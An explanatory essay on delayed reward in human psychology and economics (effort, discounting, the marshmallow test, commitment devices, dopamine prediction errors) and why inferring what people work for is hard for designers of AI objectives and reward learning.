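# Delayed reward in human behaviour and why it is hard to build into AI objectives

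## The claim that people work for delayed rewards

People often work for rewards that come much later. They save for a retirement decades away, and a violinist may practise scales for ten years before anyone pays to listen. Economists and psychologists call these delayed rewards, and persistence and hard work are the standard examples of people pursuing them. Delay is also central to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, because an action may bring its reward only many steps later. Since both fields use the same terms, it can seem to follow that if people value delayed rewards such as persistence and hard work, an AI that serves people should value them too.

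However, persistence and hard work are behaviours, not rewards. We can know that someone has worked hard for years without knowing what they get out of it, or when.

A student who studies every evening for an exam three years away might do so for any of three reasons. She may dislike studying but put up with it because she wants to pass (the sacrifice reading). She may have come to like the work and study for its own sake, with the exam as little more than a pretext (the intrinsic reading). Or she may want to pass, but only value a pass she has worked for (the earned reading). An observer would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

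### Evidence for each reading

The cost reading is the standard one. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, trace it to an old "law of least work" in psychology, under which organisms learn to avoid whichever of two similarly rewarded options takes more effort. This also seems true of thinking. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, review experiments with a memory task in which people watch a stream of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. As N rises, people report more effort and prefer the easier version, and some give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. People will still do the work if the benefits outweigh the effort, which on this reading is why the student studies.

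*Interest and effort in learning and performance* reports that people mainly avoid wasted or unnecessary effort rather than effort itself. It also notes that learners often take effort as a sign that they are learning badly or lack ability. That could be a hazard for someone three years from any result, who has little else to judge her progress by.

Inzlicht and colleagues argue in their review that people can value effort as well as find it unpleasant. If hard work regularly precedes a reward, they suggest, the sensation of effort can itself become rewarding, much as a dog comes to like a bell that signals food. Psychologists call this learned industriousness. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pleasure in 194 people. One group did the letter-matching task for payments that rose with their effort, as measured by heart activity, while the other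 group received similar payments at random. Everyone then did sums for no pay. The group that had been paid for effort showed more activity in the muscle that produces a smile when they finished a sum, especially a hard one. Within that group, people with more muscle activity on the hard sums also gave higher ratings of pleasure. This is decent evidence that effort can become rewarding in itself, at least for the length of a laboratory session.

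A person can also move from one reading to another without any visible change. *When do we experience effort?* describes someone who reads a difficult book for a book club instead of watching television. At first the book is worth 10 units to this person and television 5, and reading feels like an effort. Half an hour later the book turns out to be good. It is now worth 15, television is still worth 5, and the feeling of effort has gone. The student might likewise fit the cost reading at the start of her first year and the intrinsic reading by the end, without the neighbour noticing.

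For the earned reading the evidence is plentiful but slightly off target. Inzlicht and colleagues report that people save more of the money they worked for than of a windfall, and share less of it, and that buyers pay more for furniture they assembled themselves. They also judge that research supports this effect, in which effort raises the worth of its product, better than it supports a value in effort itself. But a bonus for effort is weaker than a requirement of effort. In their formula, an outcome worth V becomes worth

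V + w × effort × V

where w is the weight a person gives to having worked for it. Set effort to zero and the full V remains. People do keep their windfalls. A student for whom only an earned pass counts would need a different formula, one in which the value falls to zero when the effort does.

The readings can be true of the same person at once. Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, had 40 people press a button rapidly with the little finger to win small sums. People were less willing to accept offers that required more presses, and they liked the work less, as the cost reading predicts. Yet when they played for themselves and the sums were large, the brain's electrical response to the result tended to grow with the effort they had already made. That trend fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), so it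 is only suggestive. The study also did not test effort sustained over anything like three years, since each bout of pressing lasted six seconds at most.

Two hypothetical events would distinguish the readings. The exam board could abolish the exam after the second year, or it could post the student her certificate tomorrow without requiring the exam. On a pure cost reading, she stops studying in both cases and is delighted with the certificate. On the intrinsic reading, she keeps studying in both. On the earned reading, abolishing the exam removes her reason to study, but the free certificate doesn't, so she sends it back and keeps studying. Inzlicht and colleagues make the same point more formally. A reward attached to effort arrives whether or not the effort succeeds, while a bonus on the product depends on the chance of getting the product, so the two predict different behaviour when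 the odds or the prize change, which doesn't happen on an ordinary evening.

### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for the student's situation.

A *reward* is a number that measures how good a moment, state or action is in itself, apart from what it leads to. If studying is unpleasant and people do it only to pass an exam, an evening of study has a reward of, say, −1, and passing has a large positive reward. If people enjoy studying for its own sake, the evening's reward is positive.

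The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later ones weighted less. Counting in evenings, with t for tonight, it is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the immediate reward from tonight's choice, Rₜ₊₂ is tomorrow's reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The *discount function* gives the weight of a reward at each delay. In this formula it is exponential, γ to the power of the delay. Only an exponential discount function ensures that preferences never change merely because time passes. Human discounting often looks closer to a hyperbola, which can make people reverse their choices as a tempting reward comes near.

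Over 1,095 evenings, a change of less than one per cent in gamma can turn a sensible plan into an absurd one. Suppose each evening of study gives the student a reward of −1, and she passes only if she studies on all of them. With gamma at 1, the plan is worth starting if passing is worth more than 1,095. At 0.999, the pass is discounted to about a third of its value, so it has to be worth roughly 1,990. At 0.99, it is discounted to about one sixty-thousandth, and it has to be worth about six million.

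The *value* of a state is the return expected from that state onward. A month before the exam, an evening of study is still dull, with a reward of −1, but the student's state has a high value because the pass is close and most of the studying is done. This kind of value differs from "human values", the things people care about, although some researchers connect the two. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

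The *horizon* is the number of steps between a decision and the consequences that matter for it. The student's horizon is 1,095 steps on her first evening and one step on her last.

A *terminal goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something the person wants because it leads to something else. On the cost reading, studying is instrumental, and passing may well be too, if what the student really wants is to be a doctor. On the intrinsic reading, studying is terminal. The earned reading fits this distinction less neatly, because the terminal goal is to pass by her own work, which includes how she passes as well as the result. A reward function based only on the certificate would give the same reward whether she earned the pass or was given it.

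All this assumes that the student has a reward function, and she may not. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that people appear to learn values through several systems at once, possibly with different rewards in each, and that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether. The numbers are there to make the readings precise, and nobody has measured them.

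### Three separate problems

The student's case contains three problems that discussions of delayed reward tend to conflate. The first is weighting, or how much a pass in three years should count tonight. The second is *credit assignment*, or working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome, such as which evenings led to her passing. The third is that other people have to infer what she is working for from what they can see her do.

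An agent can solve the weighting problem completely without making any progress on credit assignment. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, an article from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute on the work of DeepMind researcher Julia Haas, observes that a program built to maximise total reward can give up an immediate reward for a larger sum later, and suggests that machines may already be better than humans at delayed gratification. This is fair as far as weighting goes, because a programmer can set gamma to 0.9999, and an evening out will then hardly ever outweigh the exam.

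But a patient student still cannot tell which evenings of study mattered. With gamma at 1, the pass adds the same amount to the return of every evening before it, including the one on which she finally understood probability and the one on which she fell asleep over her notes. She has only one result to judge 1,095 decisions by. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reports that feedback on real decisions normally comes late, with little sign of which action caused it, and that a learner struggles to tell good judgement from luck.

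Lowering gamma does not help either, because it gives more credit to recent actions whether or not they affected the outcome, as Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee stress in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026). The evening before the exam would get the most credit simply because it came last. The standard formula therefore uses gamma both to set how much the future matters and as a crude guess about which actions caused the outcome.

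Corcoll and colleagues tested delayed rewards in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They held back all the rewards for technology until the end of each episode. PPO, a standard algorithm, then scored about as well as random play at every episode length from 150 to 1,000 steps. The longest of these is close to the student's own horizon. A method that moved the final reward back to the events that plausibly produced it did better than PPO at every combination of discount factor and episode length they tried.

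Assigning credit to earlier actions can also be the easy part. Suppose a tutor tells the student which topics the examiners always set. She now knows which evenings count without having sat the exam hundreds of times. People rarely learn such things by trial and error alone. But if her gamma is 0.99, she will still go out with her friends, because discounting makes the exam result worth too little to her now.

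Neither solution helps the neighbour, who could know the student's exact discount function and which evenings led to her pass, and still not know whether a certificate in the post would please or insult her.

This last problem matters to designers of AI objectives because of one popular proposal for making AI systems benefit people. Under this proposal, which Butlin takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI learns what individual humans value and derives its objectives from that. If it is wrong about what someone is working for, it will pursue the wrong thing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she chose them for her health and would rather have had the ice cream, it should look for a healthier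 ice cream. The student's assistant faces a harder version of this problem. On the cost reading, it should cut her hours by giving her better summaries and predicting the likely questions. On the intrinsic reading, that help would take away what she enjoys, and she would be happier with more difficult problems. On the earned reading, it may explain as much as she likes but must leave the work to her. Marklund and colleagues argue that the usual methods of *reward learning*, which estimate a reward function from people's behaviour, choices or ratings, do not separate means from ends. Butlin has a related worry about targeting the rewards people are born with. A life that scored well on those might lack achievement, though an innate reward for making progress in learning could restore some of it.

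## How people trade sooner rewards against later ones

Researchers can roughly measure how much a person values a later reward today. In the usual experiment, they offer a person a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, then change the sums or the delay and ask again. Suppose someone would take $500 today over $550 in a year, but would wait for $600. Her indifference point, the later sum she finds as good as $500 today, lies between $550 and $600. So a dollar in a year is worth between 83 and 91 cents to her now. Further questions narrow the range. The researchers repeat this for other delays, plot the present value of a later dollar against the delay, and look for a formula that passes near the points.

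People's discounting is usually modelled with either an exponential curve or a hyperbola. The hyperbola gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The two curves can give very different predictions. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people what sum in one month, one year or ten years would be as good as $15 now. The table gives the median answers and the answers each curve predicts when we set γ for the exponential, or k for the hyperbola, to match the one-year answer exactly.

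| Delay | Median answer | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | $16.58 | $17.92 |
| One year | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Ten years | $100 | about $2.5 million | $365 |

Neither the hyperbola nor the exponential fits well, but at ten years the hyperbola is off by a factor of less than four and the exponential by a factor of about 25,000. People asked for a lot to wait a month and then surprisingly little to wait another nine years. Most later experiments found the same shape, but the steep part seems to lie close to the present. Across the studies economists had published by 2002, measured discount rates fell as delays grew, but excluding studies with delays of a year or less eliminated the trend.

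Researchers can also summarise the answers without fitting a curve. Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, compared k with the indifference point itself and with the area under the plotted points, which doesn't depend on any formula.

Researchers have found some discounting everywhere they have looked. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices, with sums scaled to local incomes. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the money now then saw offers of $600 and $750 for waiting, while those who waited saw offers of $510 and $505. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (never patient), national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most a fifth of the variation,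 so a person's country is a weak guide to how patient they are. People discounted more in countries with higher inflation, especially where inflation was extreme. Preferring money now is reasonable in those conditions, because the same sum will buy less next year.

### A preference reversal, step by step

To see how a hyperbola produces a reversal, take k as 0.2 per day, which is very steep but keeps the arithmetic easy, and offer someone $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Today the two are worth

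100 / (1 + 0.2 × 30) = 14.29

110 / (1 + 0.2 × 31) = 15.28

so she plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later the same offer has become $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The $100 is worth its full 100, and the $110 is worth 110/1.2, or 91.67. She takes the $100. If we set the two values equal and solve for the delay, we find that she switches five days before the first payment.

An exponential discounter never switches her choice as the payments get closer. For her, the later payment is always worth 1.1 × γ times as much as the earlier one, regardless of how many days away the first payment is. She waits if γ is above 0.909 and takes the earlier payment if it is below. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof from the 1950s that only exponential discounting guarantees this consistency.

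Experimenters have found reversals of this kind in people and in pigeons. But in most experiments with people, they ask all the questions in one sitting. A person says that she would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. The experimenters don't bring her back after 30 days to see whether she still chooses to wait for the $110.

She might keep to it. Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that a perfectly patient person could give the same answers if she doubted that the money would arrive. Suppose that a promise has some constant risk of falling through each day, but she doesn't know how large the risk is. Call the daily rate λ, and suppose that her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance that the promise survives for t days, averaged over everything she thinks possible, is

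∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbola. But by day 30, if the offer still stands, she has learnt that the promise is fairly safe. With k at 0.2, the chance that it survives one more day is now 7/7.2, or about 97 per cent. The $110 is therefore worth about $107 to her, and she waits as planned. So answers from a single sitting cannot settle whether people go back on their plans.

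### How strong is the pull of the present?

Many economists use a simpler model of these changes of mind, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward counts in full, and a reward at delay t gets the weight β × δᵗ, where δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor and β is an extra discount applied equally to every delayed reward. A person whose β is 1 is an exponential discounter, and one whose β is below 1 has *present bias*.

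Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. They estimated the present-bias parameter β at 0.938 for money after correcting for selective reporting (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), and at 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias about doing real work is stronger than for money and weaker than for things people consume.

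With a β of 0.938, the textbook preference reversal does not occur. δ hardly matters over one day, so $110 tomorrow is worth about $103 today, and a person offered $100 today would wait. Present bias of this size changes her choice only if the bonus for waiting is below about 7 per cent. For rewards with a β of 0.750, any bonus below a third is too small to make her wait. This fits ordinary experience fairly well, since people are more likely to break a resolution for cake than for money.

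An earlier review, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019), collected 220 estimates from 28 articles. All the estimates came from one experimental method, the convex time budget, in which a person divides a sum between two dates at various interest rates. The review too found present bias on average, with modest over-reporting. The type of reward explained more of the disagreement between studies than anything else, although it explained less after correction for selective reporting. In studies that used money, the results also depended on how soon the "immediate" payment reached people, since a cheque that arrives next week is a poor test of how strongly an immediate reward tempts them.

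### What else goes into a discount rate

Money is a convenient reward for experiments, but people can save and borrow it. Someone with a few thousand dollars in an account at 4 per cent interest has no good reason to prefer $100 today to $150 in a year. Even if she wants to spend $100 now, she can take it from her savings and collect the $150 later. If people reasoned like this, experimenters could use their choices about money to infer the interest rate they face, but not how patient they are.

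Most people seem to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. John Warner and Saul Pleeter (2001) studied a real choice that the United States military gave more than 60,000 people during a round of cuts. A typical offer was $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The yearly payments were the better deal for anyone who discounted at less than about 17.5 per cent a year, and interest rates were then around 7 per cent. Yet more than half of the officers and more than 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Some may have done so because they had debts or could not borrow, and the yearly payments did not rise with inflation. Even so, the result is strong evidence that people discount real money heavily, because the stakes were large and the government was likely to pay.

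Risk is hard to separate from delay, because a promise of money next year is less certain than cash in hand. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) offered one group 100 Dutch florins now or 110 in a month, and 82 per cent took the money now. They offered another group a choice between a 50 per cent chance of the first payment and a 50 per cent chance of the second, and only 39 per cent chose the earlier one. If people simply disliked waiting, making both payments equally uncertain should have made little difference. Much of the immediate payment's appeal seems to have been its certainty.

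The hyperbolic shape may also come partly from mistakes in arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave 500 people a set of choices about delayed money and a matching set with no delay. Where the first set had $50 in twelve months, the second had $50 reduced by 4 per cent twelve times and paid immediately. The correct value is 50 × 0.96 to the power 12, or about $31. People undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, which produced the hyperbolic pattern even without a delay. When the researchers fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers, they got a β of 0.85, which would suggest more present bias than the average for real delays.

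In a separate experiment with real delays, people who felt sure of their choices discounted almost exponentially. Enke and colleagues therefore advise against inferring present bias from the shape of a fitted curve. They recommend offering the same pair of payments twice, once starting today and once with both dates pushed back, and comparing the choices. They find that calculation errors do not distort this comparison.

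Small changes in the question can greatly change how much people appear to value later rewards. Shane Frederick and Daniel Read (2002) asked people what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50. These answers imply that a dollar in thirty years is worth one cent today under the first question and fifty cents under the second.

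In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021) used statistics to try to explain why experiments produce different discount rates. The average annual rate in the studies they collected was 80 per cent, which makes $100 in a year worth about $56 now. Researchers tend to leave out estimates of zero or below, which look like mistakes, but keep high estimates that are just as mistaken. Correcting for this lowered the average to 33 per cent, which makes the $100 worth about $75. Rates were higher in laboratory experiments and all-student samples, and people were less patient about health than about money. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no systematic difference, which is some reassurance about the 61-country survey.

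It is well established that people generally discount later rewards. It is also fairly well established that they give extra weight to the present, at least for food, effort and other things they experience at the time. How steeply any one person discounts is much less certain, and the rate may well differ between decisions about a pension and decisions about lunch. It would therefore be unwise to treat a rate from one of these experiments as a fact about a person.

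### Waiting when it is possible to give in

In all these experiments, a person chooses once and the experimenter holds her to that choice. The student with an exam in three years has to choose again every evening, because she can always go out instead of studying. Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting mainly in young children.

In the best-known version, which Walter Mischel developed at Stanford University, a researcher leaves a child alone with a marshmallow. The child gets two if she waits until the researcher comes back, but she can ring a bell to have one sooner. In Hidden Brain's *When to Eat the Marshmallow*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd explains that children quickly understand the problem and invent ways to distract themselves, but that these methods don't work very well between the ages of three and five. Most children that age give in, typically after five or six minutes.

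The test became famous because waiting seemed to predict later success. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported in 1990 that children who had waited longer later scored higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The correlations were 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for mathematics. However, these figures came from only 35 children, all from a nursery school on the Stanford campus.

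Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) repeated the analysis with a sample of 918 children, focusing on 552 whose mothers had not finished college. The children took the test at about four and a half and could wait up to seven minutes. Each extra minute of waiting was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at fifteen. The association was about half as strong as in the original work, and it shrank by two-thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, early ability and the home environment. Most of the difference in achievement was between children who waited at least twenty seconds and those who did not. Waiting had little or no relation to behaviour at fifteen.

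Jessica Sperber and colleagues (2024) followed 702 people from the same study to age 26. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with years of education and −0.17 with body mass index, so it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in each. After similar adjustments, almost none of the associations with adult outcomes were statistically significant.

These results undermine the popular idea that the marshmallow test measures a lasting trait of willpower that shapes a person's life, but one can read too much into them. Ability and a stable home may be part of what makes a child patient, so adjusting for them may remove some of the effect the researchers are looking for. The test also samples only a few minutes of a child's behaviour at the age of four.

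### Giving up for good reasons

Neither hyperbolic nor exponential discounting explains why a child waiting for a second marshmallow gives up after five minutes and eats the first. Suppose she knows the wait is fifteen minutes, each marshmallow is worth 1 to her, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per minute. At the start, two marshmallows are worth 2/(1 + 0.05 × 15), or 1.14, so she decides to wait. After ten minutes they are worth 2/(1 + 0.05 × 5), or 1.60, while the single marshmallow, which she could have eaten at any time, is still worth 1. Under either curve, waiting becomes more attractive each minute, so a child who chose to start waiting should keep waiting.

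In the money example, the person's preference reversed because the smaller reward was still in the future when she made her plan. The child could take the smaller reward from the start, so something else must make the child stop waiting.

A child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two may doubt that the second will come. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested this with 28 children between three and a half and nearly six. A researcher gave each child some worn crayons and promised to bring better art supplies if the child waited. The researcher brought them for half of the children, but came back to the other half empty-handed and apologised. The researcher then did the same with stickers before offering the marshmallow. Children who had seen both promises kept waited about twelve minutes on average, and nine of the fourteen lasted the full fifteen minutes. Those who had seen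 both promises broken waited about three minutes, and only one of the fourteen lasted. The study was small, but this is a very large difference after two minor disappointments. An observer who didn't know about the broken promises would have judged the second group impatient.

Even a child who trusts the researcher completely may not know how long the wait will be. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable (2013) argue that this uncertainty alone can make it sensible to start waiting and then stop. Suppose the researcher is equally likely to return after five minutes or after sixty. At the start, the expected wait is 32.5 minutes. If nobody has come after five minutes, the child knows she has another 55 minutes to wait. Waiting five minutes and then giving up may have been her best plan from the start, so giving up need not be a lapse of willpower.

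People may give up on a delayed reward because the longer they have waited, the longer they expect to keep waiting. Whether they expect this depends on the kind of wait. If a bus comes every twenty minutes, each minute that passes brings it closer, but the longer an email goes unanswered, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be. McGuire and Kable asked people to predict the time remaining in several everyday situations, and in some, they predicted a longer remaining wait when more time had already passed. Ordinary temptation could still explain why people give up, but quitting is poor evidence of impatience unless we know what the person expected.

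The student has both problems to some degree. She knows the date of the exam, but she doesn't know how long she will take to understand probability, or whether employers will still value the qualification when she gets it. If she stops after a year, she may have become less patient or learnt something discouraging.

### Waiting as a series of decisions

Sukumar, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Temptation*, bring temptation back in by treating a wait as a sequence of choices between persisting and giving in. Their agent discounts the future, finds persisting an effort, and has willpower that goes up and down. In simplified form, at each step it compares

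value of giving in = smaller reward − willpower at this moment

value of persisting = −effort + γ × expected value of the best choice at the next step

and takes whichever is larger. The second line refers to the next step, which has its own pair of values, and so on until the larger reward arrives. One works the values out backwards from the end. An agent that expects to be weak later on has less reason to persist now, because it may pay the cost of waiting and then give in anyway.

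In the model, a person can therefore sincerely intend to wait but give up halfway because of one bad moment, even though her discount rate, her expectations and the rewards haven't changed. The researchers fitted the model to the behaviour of people playing an online game in which they chose a queue and worked their way to the front. They then used it to design bonuses for individual players, and these bonuses helped the players persist.

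Even a small chance of giving in to temptation adds up when the temptation recurs. Suppose that the student resists going out on 99.9 per cent of evenings, and that her chance of giving in doesn't depend on what happened before. Over three years this compounds just as a discount factor does, so she has only about one chance in three of never lapsing. At 99 per cent she has almost no chance. If a single lapse ruins the plan, she needs near-perfect self-control. Most real plans are more forgiving, since a student who misses a Tuesday can study on Wednesday, which may be part of why people manage to finish long projects at all.

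### Tying one's own hands

People do pursue delayed rewards, but unevenly. The same person may be patient about money and impatient about food, and may wait for one researcher but not another. She may also abandon a plan she still thinks was good. Many people seem to know this about themselves, because they take steps to avoid changing their minds.

Economists call such a step a *commitment device*, an arrangement that removes a tempting option in advance or makes it less attractive. Examples include a savings account that locks until a chosen date and a student giving her games console to a friend until the exam is over. An exponential discounter with steady willpower would have no use for one, because she expects to carry out her plan anyway and would rather be free to change it if her circumstances change. So when people accept a restriction that brings them no other benefit, it suggests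 they expect their later choices to go against what they want now.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) compared two classes on a course for working professionals. Students in one class chose their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for each day late. Early deadlines brought no advantage in marks, and students could finish early without them, so the safest choice was to set all three for the last day of the course. Only about a quarter of the students did so, and most bound themselves to earlier dates. Students in the other class, whose teacher imposed evenly spaced deadlines, got better marks on average. The students who chose their own deadlines seem to have known that they would put things off, but underestimated how much.

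Demand for commitment can also be misleading. Enke and colleagues cite experiments in which noise or confusion accounts for some of it. In one, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered members of a fitness centre contracts that paid them only if they came often, and contracts that paid them only if they came rarely. Many accepted both kinds, although it is hard to see how someone could need help both to go more and to go less.

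A savings experiment in the Philippines gives better evidence, because the researchers checked who wanted the restriction and what happened afterwards. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank that offered 710 of its customers an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account. Of these customers, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Women who had shown preference reversals in an earlier survey were more likely to do so than other women. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group.

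## What keeps people working before the payoff arrives

A locked savings account needs no further work from its owner, but a student has to keep studying. Even if she gives away her games console, she still has to open the book on more than a thousand evenings before she gets any reward from the exam.

People learn less well from results that come late, even by a few seconds, so learning from experience that studying is rewarded may not fully explain why she keeps at it. Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, had 290 people play stockbrokers who bought shares in two made-up companies by pressing two keys. Each press cost one share and earned three. They traded in two cities. In one, the result appeared on the screen at once. In the other, it appeared five seconds later, and people pressed less often. At the end, 237 of them reported which key bought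 shares in which company. They scored 1.24 out of 2 on average for the city with immediate results and 0.96 for the city with the delay.

People's lower scores suggest that the delay interfered with credit assignment. If it had only made the shares seem less valuable, people would have pressed less but still known which key did what. They may have kept pressing during the five seconds and lost track of which press had produced which result. The student has the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because she does many things between any one evening's work and the exam.

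The game also included a test for habit. The researchers told players that one company had crashed and the other was doing well, then let them carry on without seeing any results. Players who were pressing keys for the shares, rather than out of habit, should then favour the healthier company. They favoured it in the city with immediate results but not in the city with delayed ones. This evidence is weaker than the drop in pressing, because the planned comparison was significant only when the researchers pooled their three experiments.

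Other experiments support this. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* compared gaps of zero, two and five seconds between a cause and its effect. With longer gaps, people rated the cause as weaker and were worse at distinguishing a cause that worked 75 per cent of the time from one that worked 50 per cent of the time. In *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025) had people make other decisions during the delay. Choosing one picture over another brought no immediate reward, but it determined whether a later choice between two different pictures would be rewarded. People responded to this in very different ways.

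People also rely too much on whatever they find out first. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, found that people gave too much weight to immediate information about a reward, even though getting it early didn't benefit them, and that this bias grew over time. Students may make a similar mistake. Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork (2008) taught people to recognise the styles of different painters, either one painter at a time or with the painters mixed together. Mixing worked better on a later test, yet most people thought that studying one painter at a time had worked at least as well, probably because it felt easier at the time.

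A student who sits an exam only once can't learn to study for three years by trial and error on the exam itself. She needs either knowledge from another source or rewards that arrive earlier.

The earlier rewards could be quite small. With a discount factor of 0.99 per evening, the pass had to be worth about six million to make up for evenings she valued at −1 each. An added reward of slightly more than 1 each evening would also be enough, as would a grade worth about 35 at the end of every thirty evenings.

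### Signals that come before the reward

Anything that has come to predict a later reward can act as an early reward itself. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues showed how this might work by recording dopamine neurons in monkeys. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release when things turn out better than expected. At first the neurons fired when a monkey got juice. After a light had come on before the juice many times, they fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

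The usual explanation is that these neurons signal a prediction error, the difference between how good the future looks now and how good it looked a moment ago. Unexpected juice produces a positive error, which raises the value of the light that came before it. Once the light has value, its arrival also produces a positive error, which raises the value of whatever came before the light. After enough repetitions, value has spread backwards along a chain of events. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of error.

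A good mark in a practice exam could have the same role for the student as the light. Once she has learnt that good marks come before good results, the mark itself feels rewarding, and in time finishing the chapter that led to it might feel rewarding too.

The evidence for this account in animals is strong but disputed. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the difference between the total reward still to come and the total predicted. According to *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, the neural wiring performs the calculation. When researchers stimulated the neurons that carry value signals to the dopamine system, dopamine neurons responded much as the temporal-difference equation predicts, with a discount factor below 1. But some researchers doubt that temporal-difference learning explains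 how dopamine changes behaviour. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022), for example, argue that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to find its cause.

The simplest version of the account also leaves out useful information. Sousa (2024) points out that the animal learns only an average of discounted future rewards, which combines a reward's size and delay into one number. Suppose one reward of 1 comes after one second and another of 4 comes after three seconds. If value halves with each second of delay, both are worth 0.5 now, and the animal can't tell them apart by that number. If value falls by only a tenth each second, they are worth 0.9 and 2.9. An animal with both sets of values could work out the size and delay of each reward.

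*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) reports such a mixture in mice. Eight mice learnt that each of four smells was followed by water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.375 seconds. Some of the 50 dopamine neurons analysed responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The researchers could estimate when the water was due from the pattern across all the neurons.

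Across the neurons, an exponential curve fitted the responses slightly better than a hyperbola. But an average of many exponentials with different rates can look like a hyperbola, which may be one reason people's choices appear hyperbolic. The mathematics is the same as in Sozou's example of a promise with an unknown risk, except that here the rate varies between neurons.

A companion paper by Margarida Sousa and her colleagues reached a similar result. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), dopamine neurons in mice differed in their sensitivity to a reward's size as well as its delay. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to late rewards, although the differences between neurons remained. If human brains adjust in the same way, patience may depend partly on how long a person's rewards have usually taken to arrive. That would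 fit the behaviour of the children who gave up on the marshmallow after seeing two promises broken.

All this happens on a scale of seconds. In a 2023 preprint of the mouse study, Masset and colleagues put the average discount factor at 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, a reward 9.375 seconds away keeps about 0.4 per cent of its value. Even at 0.77, one standard deviation higher, it keeps about 9 per cent, and a reward a minute away keeps almost none. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* also reports different time scales in different parts of the rat brain. It suggests that animals may need time scales ranging from less than a second, for song, to hours, for hunting, but no one has found a dopamine neuron that responds to something years away, such as an exam.

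Dopamine can therefore explain why a good mark feels good, but it doesn't connect tonight's work directly to the exam. It is also not obvious how the mark became rewarding. The monkeys had tasted the juice many times after seeing the light, but the student has never passed this exam, so her marks must have become rewarding through earlier exams or through how her parents responded when she brought good marks home.

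### Planning from what other people know

People can work for a reward they have never experienced. They can reason that studying leads to passing exams, passing exams to medical school, and medical school to a job as a doctor, without having done any of these things. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *model-based* learning. As Zalabak and colleagues (2026) describe it, the learner chooses actions by simulating their consequences in an internal model of how the world works.

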